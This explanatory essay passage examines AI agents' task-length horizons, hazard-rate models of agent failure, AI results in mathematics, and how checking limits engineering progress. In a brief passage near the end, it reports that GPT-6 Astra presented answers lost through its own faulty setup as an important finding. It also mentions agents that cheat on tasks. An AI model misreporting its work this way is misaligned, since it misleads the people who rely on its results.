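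For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the work of solving 3SUM by less than 2%, even if each step takes no longer than before. The list would need about 10^376 numbers to halve the work. A sceptic who had cited the 3SUM hypothesis as a limit on superintelligence would have been wrong about the mathematics but right that nobody could do the calculation much faster on any real list. Other conjectures might fail by much more, and we cannot tell in advance which ones.

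No new method can overcome a proven limit, but the limit may apply only to the hardest cases. In 2015 the mathematicians Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every idealised quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. A superintelligence could not write such an algorithm, but it could still calculate the gap for many particular materials. Similarly, AlphaFold predicts the structures of most natural proteins, although finding the best fold is thought to be intractable in general. A designer can choose materials whose gaps are easy to calculate, but if the calculation relies on an approximation that nobody has tested on similar materials, someone will have to measure a sample.

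## Do the errors of AI agents compound as the simple model says?

Under the product rule, a small gain in step accuracy makes much longer tasks achievable, provided that the risk of a fatal error is the same at every step. Nobody can test that assumption properly on rockets, because there are few of them and each new design is different. AI agents are easier to study because researchers can give them the same task as often as they like. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line.

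Much of the evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed scoring each agent by its time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon measures difficulty and has little to do with how long an agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

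*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a grader can quickly and cheaply judge right or wrong. That increase is about 4.75 doublings in twenty months, or one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than the reported trend, but the comparison is rough because the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tasks.

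### The tasks and the people

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The shortest tasks take about a second. The November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended tasks that need judgement, at which models are weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

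A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

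To find out how long each task takes, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and if it has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. The professionals are new to the problem, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

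Each agent then attempts every task several times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, and a third of the time on tasks twice as long as h. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its β was almost exactly 1.

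### How far off the figures could be

Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide largely because the model could do nearly everything in the task set as it then stood, so few tasks were hard enough to show where its limit lay.

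In a March note on its own assumptions, METR (2026) says that the choice of tasks affects its horizon estimates more than the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

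The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they look, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One attempt to correct for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though the method could easily be wrong by a lot.

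The rate of growth is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting the attempts at which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. It makes sense that the doubling time changes so little, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. But if stronger people did METR's harder tasks, for example, the error would grow with task length and the true doubling time could be different. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

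### A half-life for agents

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested that a constant hazard rate, the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of human working time, could explain METR's results. An agent's chance of success is then

0.5^(t/h)

and the time horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice and call it two days' work.

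An agent with a half-life of 27 hours has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of failing in each minute. The product rule applies with minutes in place of steps, so raising the required chance of success from 50% to 99% again divides the manageable task length by 69, from 27 hours to about 23 minutes.

Ord's curve fit METR's data roughly as well as METR's curve did, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. He compared the fits by eye and asked for a formal test. His model predicts that the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 25%, which was within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

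Human results already looked different from those of AI agents. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate implies that they would succeed on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at noticing and repairing their own errors. Ord also pointed out a more mundane possibility: the human figures mix strong and weak performers, and the weak ones fail early, so the results for long tasks come mostly from the strong ones.

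### A hazard that falls

Gus Hamilton then reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how long bearings and other parts last. It adds one number, k, known as the shape parameter:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out, and if k is below 1, it falls. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values close to 0.6, and that it had changed little as models improved. For people, k was about 0.37. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so the better fit alone would prove little. Ord was convinced, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because every model deviated from a constant hazard rate in the same direction.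 He withdrew his earlier hypothesis in February 2026.

To find the length of task that an agent completes with probability s, turn the formula round:

t = h × (ln(s)/ln(0.5))^(1/k)

The table applies four curves to the same 27-hour horizon. The slope and shape values come from earlier models and from people, so the rows are illustrations, not measurements of any current system.

| Curve | Length completed 80% of the time | Length completed 99% of the time | Success on a 54-hour task | Success on a 270-hour task |
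|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 25% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 (agents) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 35% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 1.3 hours | 1 second | 41% | 20% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 33% | 9% |

All four curves agree at 27 hours by construction, and they stay fairly close up to the 80% success level, but they differ widely at 99%. With k at 0.6, requiring 99% reliability shortens the tasks an agent can handle by a factor of about 1,160, compared with 69 under a constant hazard. On tasks much longer than the horizon, a falling hazard improves the odds. With the same k, an agent would finish a 270-hour task 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. Somebody who can make many attempts and recognise a success would care most about the last column, and somebody with a single attempt would care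 most about the 99% column.

The 99% column is hard to take literally. By the same formula, a person with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take one second, yet people can copy a telephone number more reliably than that.

We can't tell from the data which curve is right at that end. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, though Ord reports that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

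METR's March note gives an idea of how fragile a 99% horizon would be. Agents sometimes fail tasks that ought to be trivial, and those failures flatten the curve METR fits to the results. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record, and its 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to over two hours. Extending the two curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds for the real record and about four minutes for the altered one.

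Agents may also fail a minimum share of tasks, however short the tasks are. In one variant, METR assumed that no agent succeeds more than 99.5% of the time, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Under a constant hazard rate, that limit would cut the 99% horizon from 23 minutes to 12. An agent that failed more than one trivial task in a hundred would have no 99% horizon.

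Opus 4.6 is still evidence against a constant hazard rate. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon should have been nearly four hours. METR's curve puts it at about 70 minutes, and the highest estimate from METR's alternative curves is only double that.

### Easy tasks and impossible ones

METR records whether each attempt passed or failed, but doesn't observe how the hazard changes during an attempt. Hamilton's curve comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, so the hazard could appear to fall as a task goes on even if every agent's risk were constant within each task.

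Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers. Its chance of a fatal error in each hour is 50% on the first kind and 1% on the second. It will succeed on 74.5% of one-hour tasks. Assuming a constant hazard across all tasks, we would then predict success on about 5% of ten-hour tasks, but the true figure is 45%, nearly all of it from the second kind. In 2025, before Hamilton's analysis, Ord had raised the possibility that his constant hazard might hold for each task but not show up in the combined results for this reason.

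Repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ this much. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a separate coin toss, six attempts would have given the same result every time on only about 3% of the tasks.

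So the 50% in a 50% time horizon is mostly a statement about which tasks an agent can do, and only partly about luck within a task. That changes what a second attempt is worth. With independent even chances, ten attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. If a third of the tasks are hopeless, a third are certain and the rest are coin tosses, ten attempts bring the total from 50% to just under 67% and further attempts add almost nothing. (Some of the hopeless tasks may only be hard. An agent with a 10% chance at a task fails six times in a row more than half the time, so patience might rescue a few of them.)

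The hopeless third resembles the false belief that made whole designs fail in the earlier calculation, because more careful execution doesn't help in either case. The agent either lacks something the task requires or makes the same mistake each time. But a better model can supply what was missing. On one of METR's public tasks, which involves training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed every attempt. If the argument from engineering success is right, we should expect this sort of change from a more capable mind, but a calculation that counts only slips would not include it.

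Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and thirty minutes. Under the simple model, an agent with a one-hour half-life should succeed on 98% of two-minute tasks and 71% of thirty-minute ones, which is hard to reconcile with so small a rise. Presumably the extra minutes in that range are often spent on work that takes a person time but carries little risk of error for a machine, such as typing and looking up commands.

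### Inside a single task

Testing whether errors compound within a task requires checking the individual steps. Sinha and colleagues did this in the 2025 experiment that found errors were more likely after earlier errors. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Because the model had been given the knowledge and the plan it needed, any failure was in carrying out simple instructions for a long time.

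Small models that were almost perfect on the first turn still went wrong much sooner than large ones. The product rule explains part of this, but step accuracy also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if it changed the total by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so the fall did not come from counting one early mistake repeatedly.

Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text the model had to track. To isolate the rest, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made next. Larger models handled the length better but were no less affected by errors in the record.

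Letting models reason in writing before each answer did help. Models trained to do this were hardly affected by the errors in their history, and they could also handle many more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 managing over a thousand.

A rising error rate within a task is compatible with a falling hazard across tasks, since Sinha and colleagues followed one long task with steps of fixed difficulty, while Hamilton's data mix tasks of every kind. If the first mistake is fatal, it matters less that mistakes make later ones more likely, because the project has already failed. It matters more when mistakes can be repaired, because an agent must be especially accurate after a mistake to find the fault, and the models Sinha and colleagues tested made more errors at that point.

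In *h1*, also from 2025, Motwani and colleagues tested whether getting better at single steps is enough for long tasks. They joined school maths problems into chains in which the answer to one problem feeds into the next, and trained a small language model on chains of increasing length, rewarding it only for the final answer. Training on single problems alone improved the model's performance on long chains much less than training on chains did. A model can be good at every problem in a chain without being good at carrying results forward and using them in the right place, which the chain also requires.

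Together with the running-total experiment, this suggests that the product rule is incomplete rather than wrong. Sinha and colleagues compared models and found that small differences in step accuracy lead to large differences in how long a task a model can complete. But staying accurate over a long task is partly a separate skill, which step accuracy on short tasks doesn't measure. The skill seems fairly general. Training the model on chains of school problems also raised its accuracy on some competition-level maths tests, at best to about double.

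Both experiments used tidy artificial tasks and models that are now old. Today's leading agents all reason before they act, so the systems that METR tests already include the remedy that Sinha and colleagues found. The GPT-5 results suggest that the remaining failures have a different cause. Accumulated random slips probably don't explain why an agent fails the same two-hour task every time, because an agent making random slips would sometimes succeed.

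As models improve, the curve seems to stretch to longer tasks but keep its shape. Hamilton found that k stayed near 0.6 while the hazard fell by the same factor at every task length. METR also tested its curves on families of tasks it had held out, and the version that predicted best gave all models the same slope and let only their horizons differ. If this continues, the 50% and 99% horizons will grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them, whether it is 69 or 1,160, will not change.

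### Twelve more months

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow in a year by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, from 27 hours to about 270, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The original study found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and early 2025. At that pace, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, from 27 hours to 89, or a little over two weeks of full-time work.

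Forecasters have disagreed about which pace to use. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January update, put recent growth at about ten times a year but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR's doubling time showed no sign of this slowdown by November.

Cotra's experience shows the risk of reacting to each new data point. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, Cotra felt that forecast was much too conservative. The November figure was 27 hours. It comes from a different set of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is much closer to the January forecast than to Cotra's higher expectations in March.

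Even if we forecast the time horizon correctly, we would know little about how much harder the achievable tasks had become. On Fithian's curve, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Nobody knows how large a step the next factor of ten will be. Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, so an exponential curve in human hours need not mean exponential growth in ability.

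The factors of ten and three also refer to the 50% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If k is 0.6 and that horizon is 27 hours, a tenfold gain raises the 99% horizon from 84 seconds to 14 minutes. If the hazard is constant, the same gain raises it from 23 minutes to nearly four hours. An engineer deciding whether to trust an agent with the only copy of something would learn more from finding out which hazard assumption is right than from watching the trend for another year.

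Few of the projects in the argument from engineering success look like METR's tasks. The James Webb telescope took tens of millions of working hours, but its builders divided them among thousands of people, and METR deliberately leaves out work that people can divide this way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that agents also seem to have much shorter horizons on everyday research inside AI companies.

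The most interesting tasks for this argument are those that nobody knows how to do, and METR's scale doesn't cover them because it measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A task that a skilled person can do in 270 hours has a place on the scale. If nobody has completed a task, METR can ask an expert to estimate how long it would take, which works when the expert can see how to do it. No expert can see how to build a molecular factory, so we can't infer from any time horizon, however long, whether an agent could build one.

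## Does AI success on checkable tasks carry over to other engineering?

AI systems have recently solved many open problems in mathematics, which are tasks that nobody knew how to do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and reports that AI systems or people had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The recently solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude.

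According to the argument from engineering success, a more capable mind will succeed where people fail, and this has started to happen in mathematics. But a computer can confirm that a proof is right by checking each step, which nobody can do with a new engine.

### Counting the attempts

In the summer of 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each solution but had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. Without that number, readers can't tell whether OpenAI solved ten problems out of ten or ten out of a thousand.

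In October, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model, or 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. The model solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. The paper puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total cost per result was something like $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap.

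OpenAI could count a success on any of the 4,000 problems, but an engineer usually needs one particular machine to work. A model with a 9% success rate will almost certainly solve some problems on a long list, but it is unlikely to solve the one that a given person needs. So it is safer to forecast that a very capable mind would build some astonishing things than to name one in advance.

The figures don't support the idea that AI systems do well in mathematics by trying huge numbers of candidate counterexamples, a method that would be little help in designing an engine. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

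### What the computer checks

Many of these proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean version of Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct a day after its release.

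OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of its October problems. It withdrew three results and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) recounts that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her, but couldn't read the paper without an AI's help. Because the result had a Lean proof, people could believe it before they understood it.

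A computer can check a proof only against a stated claim, so somebody has to make sure the claim is the right one. In mathematics this is usually easy. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, but Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement of the result is nine lines long.

It is harder to state everything that a piece of software ought to do. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one operating system. The seL4 proof covers everything in the system's specification, while the new proofs cover narrower properties. One of them, for example, shows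 that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. We also can't calculate a success rate from the 123 successes alone. Even so, work that used to take a team of specialists years is becoming something a company can do for a hundred libraries in one project.

A claim that a bridge will stand up would have to describe the steel, the wind and the soil under the piers. A computer could then check that the bridge would stand up if the description is true, but somebody would still have to drill into the riverbed to check the description of the soil.

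Few of the mathematical results have been directly useful to engineers so far, and Aaronson knew of no practical implications. One of the most striking results is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use to split signals into frequencies. The old method takes about n × log(n) steps for n data points. The new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to roughly 0.9999999999999, which saves less than one step in a trillion for a billion data points. Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once people, or AI systems, understand the new ideas well enough to apply them elsewhere.

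### Thirty attempts at a one-in-ten chance

Suppose a system solves a certain problem in 10% of its attempts and makes 30 independent attempts. If someone can check every answer perfectly, they have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding a correct one. If they can't check the answers and pick one at random, their chance is 10%, the same as with a single attempt.

Most real checks are somewhere in between. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, a the chance that a right attempt passes the check, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. The chance that an attempt is right, given that it has passed, is

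pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The table shows how often someone ends up with a right answer when p is 10% and they use the first attempt that passes.

| Check | After 30 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Passes 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones | 50% | 50% |
| Passes 90% of right attempts and 1% of wrong ones | 87% | 91% |
| Perfect | 96% | Over 99.99% |

If a check passes one wrong attempt in ten, making more attempts doesn't help, because wrong answers pass as often as right ones. The automatic grading in the programming test that Reed cited was about this unreliable.

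Any given check is also less trustworthy on harder problems, where fewer attempts succeed. If p is 1% instead of 10%, fewer than half of the attempts that pass the check in the third row are correct, because there are far more wrong attempts for each right one. A designer who takes on harder projects therefore needs better checks as well as more attempts. A superintelligence working on problems far beyond human reach would have the same difficulty unless its success rate on them stayed high.

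Developers also use checks to train AI systems. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm.

### When the check is the expensive part

If each attempt costs c, each check costs v, and each attempt has a probability p of success, a success costs (c + v)/p on average. If p is 10%, an attempt costs $100, and a check costs $1, a success costs $1,010. If a check costs $1 million instead, a success costs just over $10 million, and making the attempts free would save only $1,000. Cheaper thinking alone therefore saves little when checks are this expensive, but a better thinker could still save a great deal by raising p, since doubling the success rate halves the number of checks needed per success.

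Protein designs take moderate effort to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models designed proteins to bind to five chosen targets, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). If designs succeed or fail independently, testing 30 at that rate would give a 97% chance of finding at least one that binds, and a laboratory can test many at once.

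Specialised methods have done better. In *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* (2022), Cao and colleagues had to test tens of thousands of designs for each target because usually fewer than 1% bound. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Watson and colleagues reached 19% across five targets with an AI model built for the purpose. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), Pacesa and colleagues achieved success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the studies used different targets and different standards for what counts as binding.

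OpenAI's 11% is not a record, but it is good evidence that ability can carry over from text and code to physical objects, because the GPT-6 models are not specialised for biology. The evidence would be stronger if the GPT-6 models had not used the specialised models, which were trained on the same kind of measured structures as AlphaFold.

A protein that binds its target is also far from being a medicine. About one in ten drug programmes that entered human trials went on to approval, a success rate very similar to those of OpenAI's protein designs and its mathematics. But finding out which drug programmes succeed takes much more time and money. Running 30 of them to be fairly sure of at least one approval would take many years and billions of dollars.

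Robots could lower the cost of some physical checks by doing laboratory work that people do now. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot and gave them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. The same month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) described a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. DeepMind built its models for robots, and the factory job was much narrower, so the higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean the factory is easier than the simulation.

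A robot that succeeds with 96% of parts fails with one in 25, and has only an even chance of handling 17 in a row without a failure. That success rate may be tolerable in packing, where somebody can notice and pick up a dropped part, but it would be far too low for a long experiment in which one spilled sample ruins the rest.

### Where quick checks have not been enough

If quick checks were all that mattered, AI systems should have sped up every kind of work that has them. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, tested this by looking for changes in the rate of public discoveries. (AI agents gathered the data, and the note warns that mistakes probably remain.)

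The rate rose sharply for security flaws in software, which a researcher can often confirm by making the program misbehave. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 published vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. AI systems found at least 18 of the 39. The flaws AI systems find may be less serious on average, though. In the data-transfer program cURL, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities credited to AI in 2026 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number published grew by 45%. Attackers can take months or years to use a flaw, so the gap may narrow.

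Progress in optimization had not clearly sped up by August in any of seven long records, although its results are among the quickest and easiest to check. For example, every development version of the chess program Stockfish plays 20,000 test games against a fixed opponent. From 2013 to 2026, Stockfish gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of chess strength, with no sign of acceleration. Its developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

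METR's note offers several possible reasons. People may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, companies may be keeping their best optimizations secret, or the problems may be harder for language models. People may also have already found most of the easy improvements to a program like Stockfish through years of quick testing. Quick checks make it easy to discard bad attempts, but they only help if some attempts are good.

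Skill doesn't carry over perfectly even between two kinds of checkable work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the OpenAI model scored a record 170 for mathematics on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The model scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

### Work without an answer key

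Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Its staff judge the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. In October 2026 they gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a second round in November, again none of six models met the standard on any task.

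Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, but a model can do most things right and still fail most of the time. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each of them 82% of the time, it would meet all ten in only 14% of attempts. At 65%, it would do so in about 1%.

The zero is also partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now uses AI for part of that work. If an organisation drops each task once AI can do it, the models will always fail everything that remains. The average scores are a better guide to progress. Fable 5.1 scored 65% in October and its successor scored 82% a month later, which is a large gain if Epoch graded both rounds the same way.

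One of the failures in October resembles the false beliefs that ruin whole projects. In a pilot experiment testing other language models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An automated check for code errors would not have caught the mistake, because the code did what it was supposed to do.

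GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on Epoch's own work. A forecast based only on the benchmarks would have missed that gap. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes it harder to use them as judges where no other check exists, since a model choosing among 30 of its own drafts may pick a bad one for the same reasons it wrote it.

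OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October, when staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Writing code is usually considered checkable, so the split between checkable and open-ended tasks doesn't fully explain these results. Perhaps code for serving models is hard to test without the real hardware and traffic, or perhaps it is just difficult to write.

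### Is the gap growing?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study the effects of AI on society, argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. If they are right about the gap, AI's success in mathematics and code is a poor guide to what it will soon do in engineering projects whose results can't be checked quickly.

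But models are also improving at hard-to-score work, as Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's November tests. OpenAI's success rate on delegated tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. If the curve that METR fits to its own results applies here, the length of task that agents complete half the time grew by a factor of about 2.9 in those seven months, doubling every 4.6 months. On METR's mostly checkable tasks, it doubled every 3.6 months. The gap between the two kinds of work would then be growing, but only because models are improving very fast at checkable work and slightly less fast at hard-to-score work.

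That comparison is rough. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and they probably hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But much of what they delegate is well defined. In an earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so its figures for delegated tasks leave out some of the most open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

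When engineers have had no way to check a design, they have often invented one. A wind tunnel lets them test the shape of a wing in an afternoon, and a machine that bends a metal sample a million times can simulate years of flying. An AI system that was good at inventing such tests could turn much open-ended engineering into checkable work, and then apply the methods that have succeeded in mathematics.

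In one METR task that measures roughly this kind of skill, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. A year ago the best models were "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". But METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.
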